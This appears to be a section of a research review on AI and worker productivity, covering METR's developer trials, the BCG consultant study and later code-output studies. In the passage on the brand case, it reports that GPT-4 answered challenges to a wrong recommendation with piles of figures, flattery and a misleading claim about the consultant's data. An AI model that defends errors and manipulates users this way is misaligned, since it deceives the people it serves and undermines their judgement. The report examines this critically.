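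Becker and colleagues reply that they randomised tasks rather than people and did not choose the developers at random, so they need not treat the 16 as a sample from a larger population when calculating their main interval. They also tried methods that allow for similarities among one person's tasks. Most gave much the same interval, but one, which repeatedly drew new sets of developers from the 16 and then new sets of tasks from each, gave a somewhat wider one. Since the main interval starts at only +2%, a wider one must come very close to zero or include it. The slowdown is reasonably well established for these developers and tasks, but less so for similar developers elsewhere.

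The results for individual developers are too noisy to interpret. The researchers estimate that AI slowed down three quarters of the developers, but each person's estimate rests on a few tasks. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, Ruby, a participant who works on the code of the discussion site LessWrong, says the interval for his own estimate ran from a 200% slowdown to a 40% speedup. He wondered whether this disproved his memory of being faster. One of the researchers replied that it didn't, because the estimates for single developers were too noisy.

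The evidence that developers overestimated AI's benefit is stronger than the evidence that AI slowed them down. Even if the true slowdown were only 2%, the favourable end of the interval, the developers' average forecast would have been wrong by 26 percentage points and their recalled estimate by 22. METR (2025) explains that the researchers considered "Developers Overestimate Speedup" as the heading of their main chart for this reason, and because they expected the gap to hold in more settings than the slowdown. They kept the slowdown in the heading because they trusted their measurement, and because leaving it out would have let their own belief in AI's abilities shape what they told people. The slowdown was in some tension with METR's earlier research on those abilities.

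For this report, the gap between the developers' estimates and the measured results matters more than the slowdown. Even if AI had had no effect on completion times, the developers would still have badly misjudged its effect.

Recht (2025), in *Are developers finally out of a job*, makes a different kind of statistical complaint. He would rather have seen simple averages and a file listing the developer, condition and time for each task than a long series of robustness checks. METR has since made the dataset public. Recht thinks the analysis is no worse than usual for quantitative social science, and he accepts that people are far too optimistic about AI's productivity gains. He also concludes that even expert developers aren't great at predicting how long tasks will take. That seems a little harsh, since their average forecast for unaided work was close to the actual time.

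### Self-reported times and no placebo

The developers reported their own completion times and knew whether they had used AI, so their beliefs could have biased the reports. Because they believed AI was saving them time, any such bias would probably have shortened the times they reported with AI and hidden some of the slowdown.

The researchers also checked the developers' reported times against screen recordings. For tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 25% when measured by recording length and 24% when measured by the developers' reports. This close match makes careless or biased timekeeping an unlikely explanation for the slowdown.

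Knowing whether AI was allowed on a task could also have changed how developers worked, and the trial could not hide this from them because a coding assistant has no placebo. Developers might have tried especially hard on AI-disallowed tasks to prove they could beat the machine. Researchers call this the John Henry effect, after the folk hero who raced a steam drill. Newman argues that the effect should fade as the novelty wears off, and points out that the slowdown did not taper over the trial. This is some evidence against the effect, though some developers might have kept up the extra effort for a month.

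Taking part may also have encouraged developers to use AI more than they should. The instructions let them choose how much to use it, but several said afterwards that being in the study had led them to overuse it. Newman reports that developers who said they had used AI as normal completed 70 tasks, those who had been experimenting completed 119, and those who had used it as much as possible completed 57. Developers who were not using AI in their usual way therefore completed more than 70% of the tasks.

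The slowdown was smaller among the normal users, but they were still not faster with AI. Becker and colleagues see no clear effect of these differences, though one would be hard to detect with so few developers in each category. The developers probably used AI somewhat more in the trial than they would have unobserved, so it is an imperfect test of how they would choose to delegate work to AI.

Developers sometimes used AI on tasks where it was disallowed, but this does not explain the result. The researchers found AI use in three of 54 recordings of these tasks, and at least one case was apparently accidental. Such violations make the two conditions more alike, which would tend to shrink the difference between them. The researchers had already excluded one developer's work for widespread cheating.

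Unfinished work might have distorted the comparison if developers had given up on hard tasks more often in one condition. Of the tasks they had committed to, developers failed to finish seven where AI was disallowed and six where it was allowed. The slowdown was 21% among developers who finished everything. Developers deliberately dropped another 24 tasks, most often because they were too hard, and told the researchers that these decisions had nothing to do with whether they could use AI.

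Some finished tasks had not been through review by the end of the trial, so the researchers estimated their review time as the average for their condition. As a more demanding test, they then assumed that these tasks would need an extra hour of work in one condition and none in the other, though real review work averaged only 9 to 15 minutes. The slowdown was 14% or 23%, depending on which condition got the extra hour.

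### Would more practice have helped?

Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before the trial. Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, suggests in a post about the study by Becker and colleagues that AI coding tools take much longer to learn than people expect. On this view, the developers were still learning to use the tools during the trial.

The trial gives this idea little support over the first few dozen hours of use. Developers who had used Cursor before were slowed down about as much as those who hadn't. Excluding up to the first eight AI-allowed tasks from each developer made no meaningful difference. And 93% of the developers had already used AI tools such as ChatGPT.

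Willison points to the one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience, who was faster with AI. But after the paper appeared online, a second developer, who was slower with AI, corrected their reported experience to over 100 hours of Cursor use before the trial. With both developers included, the estimate for the most experienced users changes from about 25% less time to roughly no effect. Two people are too few to settle the question, and Becker and colleagues say more research is needed.

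Nate Rush, who led the trial with Joel Becker, replied to Willison that inexperience doesn't explain why this trial came out differently from earlier studies. Those studies had found that AI sped up developers with similar or less experience of their tools. He added that the outside reviewers who worried about experience before the result was known were mostly concerned about whether developers could write good prompts, and nearly all the developers had written prompts before. The expert forecasters were also told that only 25% of the developers had used Cursor, which was lower than the true figure, and they still predicted that AI would save a lot of time.

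Rush adds that long practice with AI might make people worse at programming without it. A later trial could then find a bigger benefit from AI only because the developers had become slower without it. He accepts that some skills may take hundreds of hours to acquire, which the trial can't rule out.

Willison's theory could therefore still explain the slowdown, but it explains the misjudgement much less well. We might expect people who are struggling to learn a tool to notice that it is slowing them down for now, but these developers believed they were already benefiting.

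### The tasks that stayed out

The limit of about two hours made the tasks smaller than the developers' usual work. One developer said the tasks were the same kind as usual, but "sampled from the small end". The trial also left out other parts of the job, such as reviewing colleagues' code and discussing designs.

Becker and colleagues think the use of short, clearly defined tasks could have affected the result in either direction. Such tasks tend to suit AI, which would make the slowdown even more surprising. But they also suit an expert who already knows where to make the change and has less to gain from help.

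In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, Ruby describes a selection effect that is harder to dismiss. He says he held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI. He also left out large, open-ended projects, which AI might have helped with more, because they were hard to package for the study. Assigning tasks by coin flip makes the comparison fair among the tasks developers submitted, but it can't correct for the ones they withheld.

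Developers who depend heavily on AI may also have stayed out of the trial because it would take AI away for half their tasks. Nobody gave this reason during recruitment, but one participant said afterwards that it would probably keep them out of a future study. If the trial missed the keenest AI users and the tasks best suited to AI, then AI may have been more useful to open-source developers in early 2025 than the results suggest.

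If developers left some tasks out of the trial, 19% could be a poor estimate for their work as a whole. But their forecasts and later survey answers were about the tasks they did submit, so the missing tasks would not make those beliefs any more accurate.

Ruby's account also shows how hard it is to act on a result like this. He could accept that AI had slowed him down in February, when he took part, but found it much harder to believe that the models he was using when the study came out were doing the same. When another reader accused him of looking for reasons to dismiss the finding, he agreed that it should make him less confident that he was now faster. The models had improved, so he may have been right, but he was relying on the same kind of impression that had misled the group a few months earlier.

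### What METR does not claim

Becker and colleagues worried that people would take the trial as proof that AI tools are useless. They caution that their developers do not represent most programmers and that the trial does not show whether AI speeds up work in other fields. They think their results are consistent with large time savings on small new projects or in unfamiliar code, because the developers' deep knowledge of big, mature projects left AI less room to help. Even within the trial, AI may have sped up some developers and some tasks.

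The result also does not rule out a benefit from using the same models more skilfully or adapting them to a particular project. The paper mentions early signs that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working on its own, could often write the core of a solution for some of these projects, though it tended to leave out required tests and documentation. Becker and colleagues thought that better systems might soon speed up developers like these, and began a second trial in August 2025 to find out.

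## How the consultants and developers actually used the AI

Random assignment let both research teams measure how access to AI changed people's results, but didn't show how the change came about. To study that, METR had recordings of the developers' screens, and the BCG experiment had the consultants' chats with GPT-4. These records can suggest where time went or how a mistake got into someone's work. They are weaker evidence about causes, because the developers and consultants chose how to use AI, which leaves room for selection effects.

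### Where the developers' time went

Becker and colleagues labelled 128 screen recordings by hand, covering 143 hours, or 29% of the time developers spent on the tasks. For each step of about ten seconds, the researchers marked whether the developer was writing code, testing it, looking for information, managing files and versions, prompting an AI, waiting for it, reviewing its output, or doing something else or nothing. They then dropped any recording that was broken for more than a tenth of its length, that showed someone using AI against the rules, or whose length differed by more than 20% from the time the developer reported. This left 84 hours of work on 74 tasks, 44 with AI allowed and 30 without.

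When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. Instead, they wrote prompts, waited for the AI (about 4% of their time), and reviewed and cleaned up its output (about 9%). They also spent somewhat more of their time idle, with nothing happening on the screen.

For a job that takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it allowed, those shares come to about 5 minutes of waiting and 11 of reviewing. If the waiting had disappeared and nothing else had changed, the slowdown would have fallen from 19% to about 14%, so slow responses can't explain most of it. Removing the reviewing too would have cut it to about 4%. But developers couldn't have skipped the reviewing without letting in bad code, which would also have taken time to fix later.

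The recordings probably give a better picture of short jobs than long ones, because the 74 tasks averaged a little over an hour each, compared with about two hours for the trial as a whole. Idle time is also hard to interpret. One developer said he went on Twitter while the AI was working, but a developer whose screen is still might also be thinking about the problem.

### Rejecting and repairing AI code

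The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the pieces of code that Cursor generated. After rejecting one, they either tried a different prompt or wrote the code themselves. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before undoing all the changes and starting again without it.

All the developers told Becker and colleagues that they had to modify the AI-generated code they accepted, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. Three quarters said they read every line.

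A tool with a low acceptance rate can still save time if developers spot bad code quickly, and one good suggestion might make up for several bad ones. But it is more puzzling that the developers thought the AI had cut their time by 20% when they had rejected most of what it produced. Evidently, people can be good at recognising bad code and still misjudge how much time they lose to it.

Developers prompted no AI model in 16.4% of the 44 usable recordings where AI was allowed, although they may still have used AI autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types. This shows that they chose when to use AI, but not whether they chose well, since nobody knows how long those tasks would have taken with more help.

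### Twenty-one possible causes

Becker and colleagues listed 21 features of the trial that might have contributed to the slowdown and sorted them by the evidence for each.

| Contribution to the slowdown | Possible causes |
|---|---|
| Likely (5) | Over-optimism about AI; familiarity with the project; large and complex projects; unreliable AI output; unstated knowledge about the project |
| Unclear (10) | Overuse of AI because of the trial; unrepresentative tasks; AI leading developers to do extra work; the order of the tasks; who agreed to take part; trading speed for ease; poorer code at first submission; below-average skill with AI; slow AI responses; not getting the best out of the models |
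| Unlikely (6) | An unfamiliar code editor; cheating or too little use of AI; unfinished tasks; the way of measuring time; the statistical method; outdated models |

The sorting is a matter of judgement. Some of the evidence comes from estimating the slowdown separately for different groups of tasks or developers, and the researchers strongly caution that the trial was too small for so many comparisons. Testing 21 false explanations independently at the usual 5% threshold would give about a two in three chance that at least one would look true.

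Much of the other evidence comes from surveys, interviews and the developers' notes. The researchers often asked probing questions to explore ideas they already had, and they acknowledge that this may have biased the answers. Relying on these accounts is also awkward because the people explaining what went wrong with AI believed that it had helped overall.

### Familiar code and unwritten knowledge

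For the later half of the tasks, developers rated their experience with that type of task and how much they would need to look up. Becker and colleagues report that AI slowed developers more on tasks where they had more experience and needed less outside information, and call this moderate evidence that familiarity matters.

The result about outside information relies on a three-point scale, on which developers gave a 3 if they could do the whole task from memory. But the paper describes a 3 as showing a *high* need for outside information. The mistake may be only in the description. If it is also in the analysis, the result is reversed.

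The interviews fit the idea that familiarity matters. One developer thought AI had saved three hours on a first attempt at using Git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically when, for example, a programmer saves a new version of the code. Another said AI had no chance of beating the dedicated maintainer of a very specialised part of a project. These remarks are plausible, but the first developer never did the job without AI and could only guess at the time saved, and the trial gives good reason to distrust such guesses.

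Experienced developers also know things about a project that nobody has written down. For example, a line of code may look unnecessary but keep the software working for people with an older version. One developer described a case like this and said it was very hard to give the model such knowledge. Others found that AI put its changes in the wrong place, as a newcomer to the project might. Developers then have to either explain more to the AI beforehand or correct more of its work afterward.

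The size of the projects may have made this worse. Developers described AI editing unrelated parts of a file, and one felt that it had introduced as many errors as it fixed during a big restructuring job. But the trial had no small, new projects for comparison. Becker and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which AI sped up work on small, self-contained tasks, but those studies also used different developers and mostly older models.

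These explanations help account for the slowdown, but they don't fully explain why it surprised the developers. The developers knew their projects well and said AI was less useful on familiar work, but they seem to have underestimated how much this familiarity mattered.

### Too much optimism or too much AI

Becker and colleagues use over-optimism to explain how an optional tool could do harm. A developer who expects AI to save time will keep prompting it on jobs that would go faster by hand. This can only be part of the explanation, because something else must make AI slower on those jobs.

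The developers were too optimistic about AI, but the evidence doesn't show that they would have finished sooner with more realistic expectations. Researchers could test this by telling a random half of a new group of developers about the slowdown and seeing whether that half used AI less and worked faster than the rest.

Developers could still have misjudged where AI helps even though, as noted earlier, it did not slow them down where they expected the most from it. If they overestimated the time saved by about the same amount on every task, they would be wrong about whether AI helped mainly on tasks where they expected a small saving and it actually slowed them down.

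Some developers may have overused AI because they were in a trial, as several of them said, although the paper is inconsistent about whether those developers fared worse than the others. A recording doesn't show whether someone overused AI for the sake of the study or out of optimism. The difference matters because presumably only the optimists would keep overusing it after the study ended.

AI may also have led developers to do more than the task required. One said that without it, they probably wouldn't have put as much effort into getting some Python tools right. When AI was allowed, developers wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had forecast the task would take without it. More lines do not necessarily mean more useful work, and if AI had no effect on the amount of code written, a difference that large would turn up by chance in about 16% of trials.

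If developers did more work when they used AI, some of them could have been right that it saved time compared with doing the same larger job by hand. But developers who reported doing extra work with AI were slowed down less than the others. This is some evidence that extra work didn't cause the slowdown, though it relies on the developers' own accounts.

### Saving time or saving effort

Perhaps AI made the work easier rather than faster. One developer told Becker and colleagues that tasks with AI "felt like less effort", and another said he hadn't really thought about some of the problems. A third noticed no difference in effort. After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, which the researchers take as a sign that the developers found it useful.

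The developers seem not to have realized that AI slowed them down. Knowingly accepting slower work because it was more pleasant would have been a reasonable choice, but that explanation doesn't fit their answers in the exit survey, which asked about speed.

In the other explanation, developers judged time by effort, so easier work felt quicker. Suppose a task takes 100 minutes of concentrated work by hand. With AI, it takes 80 minutes of concentrated work and 39 of waiting, skimming output and doing little. A developer who remembers mainly the concentrated part will honestly report that AI cut the time by 20%, when it actually added 19%. These numbers are invented to match the trial's averages.

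The extra idle time in the recordings is compatible with this account. So is the continued use of Cursor, but people who wrongly believe a tool saves them time have a reason to keep using it even if it saves them no effort. Becker and colleagues think it unlikely that mistaken beliefs about speed were the only reason for the continued use. They did not measure effort, but laboratory experiments described later in this report did.

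Reduced effort is also a poor explanation for the original optimism. The economists and machine-learning experts who predicted the result were even more optimistic than the developers, and they did none of the work, so they can't have mistaken easier work for faster work. At most, the feeling of ease may help explain why the developers kept believing that AI saved them time after hours of evidence against it.

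### Three ways of working on the brand case

The most detailed evidence on the consultants comes from their chats with GPT-4 on the brand case. Steven Randazzo of Warwick Business School and colleagues, including several of the researchers who ran the original experiment, analysed the work of 244 consultants. That is about two thirds of those assigned the case, so apparently nearly everyone who had GPT-4. *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026) summarises the findings, which draw on nearly 5,000 exchanges.

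The researchers sorted the consultants by who decided what needed doing and who decided how to do it. "Cyborgs", 60% of the total, set the direction themselves but worked through each step in conversation with GPT-4. They gave it roles to play, broke the problem into parts, pointed out contradictions and asked it to check its work. "Centaurs", 14%, kept control of both decisions and used GPT-4 for particular jobs. "Self-automators", 27%, handed over both. (The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.)

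*The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes a centaur who asked GPT-4 how to calculate a market's growth rate and then did the calculation in Excel. Self-automators typically copied all the data into a single prompt and finished within one or two exchanges. About 44% of them, or one in eight of all the consultants, submitted GPT-4's output unchanged, and the rest made only superficial edits.

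Centaurs were the most likely to choose the right brand. Centaurs and cyborgs wrote about equally persuasive notes, and self-automators wrote less persuasive ones. The summaries rank the groups but don't include the size of the differences. With only about 34 centaurs, the margin of error would have been about 13 percentage points either way if 80% of them had chosen correctly.

Nobody assigned the consultants to a style, so the study can't show that working like a centaur improves accuracy, though Candelon and colleagues recommend it for high-stakes decisions that demand accuracy. The centaurs may have been better analysts to begin with, or more suspicious of AI. The style could even be a result of success, since a consultant who has already worked out the answer needs GPT-4 only for a formula and some polishing, while one who is stuck has more reason to hand over the whole problem. Comparing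 consultants with similar scores on the first, unaided case would reduce these problems but not remove them. A proper test would randomly assign people to work in each style.

Candelon and colleagues also write that the consultants did not receive different instructions about how to work with AI. This seems to conflict with the original design, in which about half of the consultants given GPT-4 for this case also received the prompting overview. If the overview made people more likely to hand the work over to the AI, some of the differences between styles may reflect the training rather than the consultants' own instincts.

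The chat logs also don't show what consultants read, calculated or thought about elsewhere, only what they typed to GPT-4. A consultant who pasted in the whole case and accepted the answer might have checked it against the interview notes first, but the log wouldn't show that.

The 27% share of self-automators may not carry over to ordinary work either. Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, suggests in Walsh's *3 ways to use AI*, an article from MIT's business school, that it understates the problem because these consultants were diligent and knew that researchers were watching. That may be right, but their employer had encouraged them to use GPT-4, and the client was fictional, so they might have been more careful with a real client's money.

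The researchers also claim that centaurs strengthened their business knowledge, cyborgs became better at working with AI, and self-automators gained neither skill. The summaries support this with examples from the chats and follow-up interviews. Those examples can show what people were trying to learn, but an hour or less on one case is very little time to gain expertise.

### When consultants questioned GPT-4

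Some cyborgs asked GPT-4 to check its work and were convinced when it confidently defended a wrong answer. Randazzo and colleagues examined such exchanges in a separate paper, *GenAI as a Power Persuader*.

Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes how GPT-4 typically responded when consultants questioned its recommendations. At first, it produced more figures and arguments to support the recommendation. If the consultant persisted, it also offered apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, but its conclusion stayed the same. Under further questioning, it combined appeals to credibility, logic and emotion. In one reply, it apologised for the confusion and then suggested that the consultant hadn't supplied any financial data. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that GPT-4 supplied large amounts of unrequested data and analysis, which could overwhelm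 people and persuade them to override their own judgement.

Accounts of the study differ on its size. Walsh gives 72 consultants and 4,339 prompts, while Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives 244 consultants. Both may be right, because the 72 are probably the consultants within the larger group who tried to check GPT-4's answers by questioning it. Consultants typically spent half an hour on the case. If 72 people had written all the prompts, each would have written about 60, or roughly one every 30 seconds. An average of about 18 each among 244 people is much more plausible.

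If so, about 70% of the consultants never challenged GPT-4 in this way, so its replies to such challenges can't have misled them. The reasons it gave with its first answer might have.

The logs show what GPT-4 wrote when people challenged it, but not how many of them would have chosen the right brand if it had repeated its answer or admitted doubt. More questioning also produces more replies in which a model can argue for its answer, so some link between pushback and persuasion is almost inevitable. The researchers had also chosen a case that GPT-4 got wrong. If it had been right, the same extra figures and explanations might have looked helpful. Researchers would need its replies to challenges on both kinds of case to tell whether GPT-4 responded differently when its answer was wrong.

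Nor can GPT-4 have been immovable, if BCG was right that more careful prompting could lead it to the correct brand.

Stephen Downes, who comments on research about learning and technology, criticises the study for relying on the 2023 version of GPT-4 and doubts that the case has a correct answer. His first point is fair, since later models may respond to challenges differently. His second is less convincing, because most of the consultants without AI independently chose the brand that the researchers considered correct, which would be surprising if the evidence didn't favour it.

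### Which failures people could see

The developers could often see when AI had failed. Its code might break a test, ignore the project's conventions or change the wrong file, and another developer usually reviewed the finished work. The lost time was much harder to notice because it came a few minutes at a time, as they reworded prompts or cleaned up code.

Unlike the developers, the consultants did save time by using AI on the brand case, so those who finished early and credited GPT-4 were probably right. But some recommended the wrong brand, and the mistake was hard to notice because the note still read well. To find it, a consultant had to combine the interview notes with the spreadsheet, which GPT-4 seemed to have done already. Consultants who questioned GPT-4 instead were relying on the tool that had produced the error to find it.

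More experience would therefore have affected the two groups differently. A developer who kept careful records and sometimes tossed a coin to decide whether to use AI could eventually discover that it slowed them down on average. But a consultant could do a hundred cases like Kleding and learn nothing about GPT-4's mistakes unless someone revealed the right answers.

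## METR's second trial and why its estimate is unreliable

METR began a second trial in August 2025 to find out whether newer AI tools had changed the result. Six months later, it said the new estimate was unreliable, mainly because a growing number of developers didn't want to work without AI, even on half their tasks.

The trial had 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, who worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 code repositories. The 47 new recruits came from a wider range of projects, some of them smaller and newer. Developers again chose their own tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. By then, many open-source developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can work through a programming task with little supervision. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50.

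### A speedup with a minus sign

| | Developers | Change in completion time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR describes the result for returning developers as a "speedup of -18%". The minus sign refers to the change in completion time, so these developers took 18% less time when they could use AI. At that rate, they would finish about 22% more tasks in the same hours.

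Both confidence intervals for the second trial include zero. If AI had no effect, about one trial in six would produce a result at least as far from zero as the returning developers' result, and about half would produce one at least as far from zero as the new developers'. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, warns that the update does not prove an 18% productivity boost, although people are sharing it online as proof.

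There is better evidence that something changed between the two trials. Judging by the published intervals, a swing from +19% to −18% would occur by chance only about 2% of the time if AI's true effect had stayed the same. But the +19% describes all 16 of the original developers, and the 10 who returned may have been the ones AI had slowed down least.

METR thinks AI probably speeds up developers more in early 2026 than it did a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) goes further and says the data suggest a "material acceleration". METR relies partly on conversations with participants, which are poor evidence because developers in the first trial badly misjudged their own speed. METR's better argument is that the trial missed the work where AI saves the most time.

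### The tasks developers kept back

Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR that they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided issues that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. The share of tasks withheld is unknown.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes without AI. With AI, eight of them take 95 minutes and the other two take 20. Across all ten, AI cuts the average time from 100 minutes to 80, a change of −20%. But she dreads doing those two tasks without AI, so she submits only the other eight. The trial then measures a change of −5%.

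The example assumes that she is right about the two tasks. She might expect AI to finish them in 20 minutes and be wrong.

| Actual time with AI on each withheld task | True change across all ten tasks | Change the trial measures |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | −20% | −5% |
| 95 minutes | −5% | −5% |
| 120 minutes | 0% | −5% |

If AI would have slowed a developer down on the tasks she withheld from the trial, leaving them out makes AI look better than it is. So METR's view that its estimate probably understates the time saved depends on developers having some ability to tell where AI helps. That seems likely for the most extreme cases. A developer who expects AI to cut a task from 20 hours to 2 could be overoptimistic by about 40 percentage points, the average in the first trial, and AI would still halve the time.

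The same reasoning applies to developers who declined to take part. METR says the trial systematically missed those who expected the most from AI. It adds that the missing developers and tasks seem to be a minority, which limits the distortion, but that these developers include the most active AI users, who may be the most interesting.

The lower pay probably kept people away too. Based on its interviews and surveys, METR believes the main cause was rising expectations of AI. But pay fell just as the tools improved, so the trial can't show how many of the reluctant developers would have taken part for $150 an hour.

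### Unfinished tasks and several agents at once

In the second trial, some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done that way. In the first trial, developers left almost equal numbers of tasks unfinished with and without AI. Developers are most likely to abandon a task that is going badly, so the tasks they do finish without AI make working by hand look quicker than it was. Adjusting for forecast difficulty can't fully correct this, because nobody forecast which tasks would go badly.

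Agents also make it harder to say how long a task took. Suppose a bug would take 45 minutes to fix by hand. A developer instead spends 10 minutes instructing an agent and checking its work, and does something unrelated during the 50 minutes it runs. If the developer records the full hour it took to get the bug fixed, the task took 33% longer with AI. If they record only the 10 minutes they spent working on it, it took 78% less time. Developers who worked this way told METR they found it hard to report their time.

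Other developers said that their finished work differed between conditions, for instance in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote. Some also favoured tasks that suited AI when they had agents. Time saved on such tasks may not be worth much if the developer would otherwise have done something more important.

### What does refusing to work without AI prove?

The developers who refused could be right about how much time AI saves them. They know their own work, and some of the savings they describe are too large to be explained by a small misjudgement. The first trial's developers expected AI to cut their times by 24%, yet they agreed to work without it on half their tasks. Expecting modest savings therefore doesn't explain why more developers now refuse. Larger real savings would explain it, but so would the pay cut.

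Developers may also just find the work easier with AI. One who was reluctant to return for the second trial told METR, "I really like using AI!" Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. An Uber is both faster and less tiring, so we can't tell from the comparison whether the developer would miss the speed or the ease more.

The developers who refused may instead be mistaken about how much AI helps them, as the first trial's developers were. Someone who wrongly believes that AI halves their working time has as much reason to refuse as someone who is right.

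Even a real saving could come partly from lost practice, if developers have become slower without AI, as Nate Rush suggested they might.

In a METR survey (2026) meant to measure this attachment, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence. Nobody had to pay, the salaries were estimated by an AI model, and some respondents offered more than their estimated wage. Employers also get most of the benefit when an employee is more productive, so a worker who would really give up that much might do so mainly to make their work easier.

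Developers who refuse to take part expect to lose something they value, but that may not be time. Paying them enough to join would let researchers test whether AI saves them more time than it saves other developers. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, which could do this. It might also give everyone the same fixed tasks, or randomly assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or none. Assigning AI by developer would stop participants from choosing tasks with the random assignment in mind, but even fewer AI enthusiasts would sign up if they might lose AI completely.

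### Did developers know where AI would help?

METR's update doesn't compare the developers' forecasts with the measured effect, so it can't show whether their bias had shrunk. But METR published its data, including forecasts for each task with and without AI. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) used the data to test whether AI saved more time on tasks where developers had expected it to.

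Across the whole sample, TFD estimates that AI made developers about 6% faster. The speedup was 12% on tasks where they had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, compared with 5% on the rest. Similarly, in the first trial, AI seemed to slow developers less on tasks where they had expected it to help more.

However, this is weak evidence of discrimination. TFD gives no margin of error, and it chose the one-hour threshold after some experimentation, partly because higher thresholds produced bigger differences. An earlier attempt using the forecast number of minutes saved gave odd results.

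The threshold also favours long tasks. A developer who expects AI to halve the time on every task will forecast a saving of 90 minutes on a three-hour task and 30 minutes on a one-hour task. If AI happens to help more with long tasks, this developer will seem to know where it helps, despite forecasting the same percentage saving for every task. Comparing forecast savings as percentages, within each developer's own list, would be more informative.

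TFD also made a rough correction for the missing work. It assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing, and that AI would have helped them about as much as it helped the best cases in the data. This gives an overall speedup of about 20%. TFD chose these assumptions to favour a large speedup and doesn't present 20% as a best guess. The true speedup could still be higher, because the withheld tasks may include savings larger than any in the data.

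### How far the tools have improved

METR's time horizon gives a sense of how quickly AI has advanced since these experiments. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes successfully half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts it at about 3.5 minutes for the original GPT-4, the model behind the consulting experiment, and 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the main models in the first trial. GPT-5, which came out as the second trial began, reached 214 minutes. By May 2026, METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, about as far as its tests could reliably measure. (A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to a fifth.)

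The first trial's tasks took about 100 minutes by hand, which is longer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon, the length of task it could complete in half of its attempts. A model with a horizon of many hours might well change the result. But a time horizon measures what a model can do alone on METR's test tasks, which require no unwritten knowledge of a particular project, so it can't be converted into minutes saved for an expert maintainer.

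Most experiments also cannot show how much a better model adds. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) points out that randomised field experiments compare having AI with not having it, rather than one model with another.

### More code, and somewhat more software

Records of what developers produce avoid the problem of people refusing to work without AI, because nobody has to give it up. Their weakness is that developers choose when and how much to use AI.

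*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling output with AI. The study counted pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code that colleagues usually review before merging them. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the monthly number per active developer rose from 21 to 44.

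Some of that rise would have happened anyway. He and his colleagues measured how each developer's output changed after they began using AI, relative to the developer's coworkers in the same months, and estimated a gain of about 46%. Two methods that compare adopters only with people who hadn't yet adopted AI give smaller average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. They argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use. They are confident that AI increased output but less sure by how much.

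The gain was much larger in repositories created since 2022 (44%) than in older ones (12%, not clearly different from zero). This fits the first trial, whose developers worked on large, mature projects. It makes METR's −4% for the new recruits harder to explain, since more of them worked on young projects, where AI should have helped more. Either withheld tasks or chance could account for that result.

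Output rose by only about 12% when a developer first used AI, and continued to grow over the following months. This somewhat supports Simon Willison's suggestion that AI coding tools take a long time to learn. But the models also improved over those months, and productive developers may use AI more. When He and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of each new model, they found as large a jump at an invented release date, in a month with no launch, as at the real ones.

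A developer's count of merged changes also leaves out burdens on other people. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%. Developers didn't have to undo changes at a higher rate, which is reassuring about sudden failures but is little evidence of whether the code is deteriorating more slowly.

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) estimates that Microsoft engineers who adopted these agents in early 2026 merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have. They already had other AI tools, so this is the extra gain from agents. The authors work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells one of the two agents in the study.

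The gains shrink when researchers count finished software instead of code. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, matching each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Autocomplete raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total gain to 140%, and agents that work independently brought it to 180%. But releases, the packaged versions that people can install, rose by only 30%.

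Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the human work that remains, such as reviewing code and preparing it for release. They also found more new apps in four app marketplaces but no increase in how much people used them.

Their percentages need some care because they average each person's own change. Someone who goes from one commit a week to two counts as a 100% gain, while someone who goes from 100 to 110 counts as 10%. Developers might also adopt a tool just as they begin a busy period. The researchers matched on recent activity to reduce this problem, and found only very small effects when they applied the same method to programming tools without AI.

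These studies make it likely that many developers now get more done with AI, but they don't show whether developers judge the gain correctly. A developer who sees their commits nearly triple could easily think their productivity has too, when they are releasing only 30% more software.

### METR's later evidence on productivity

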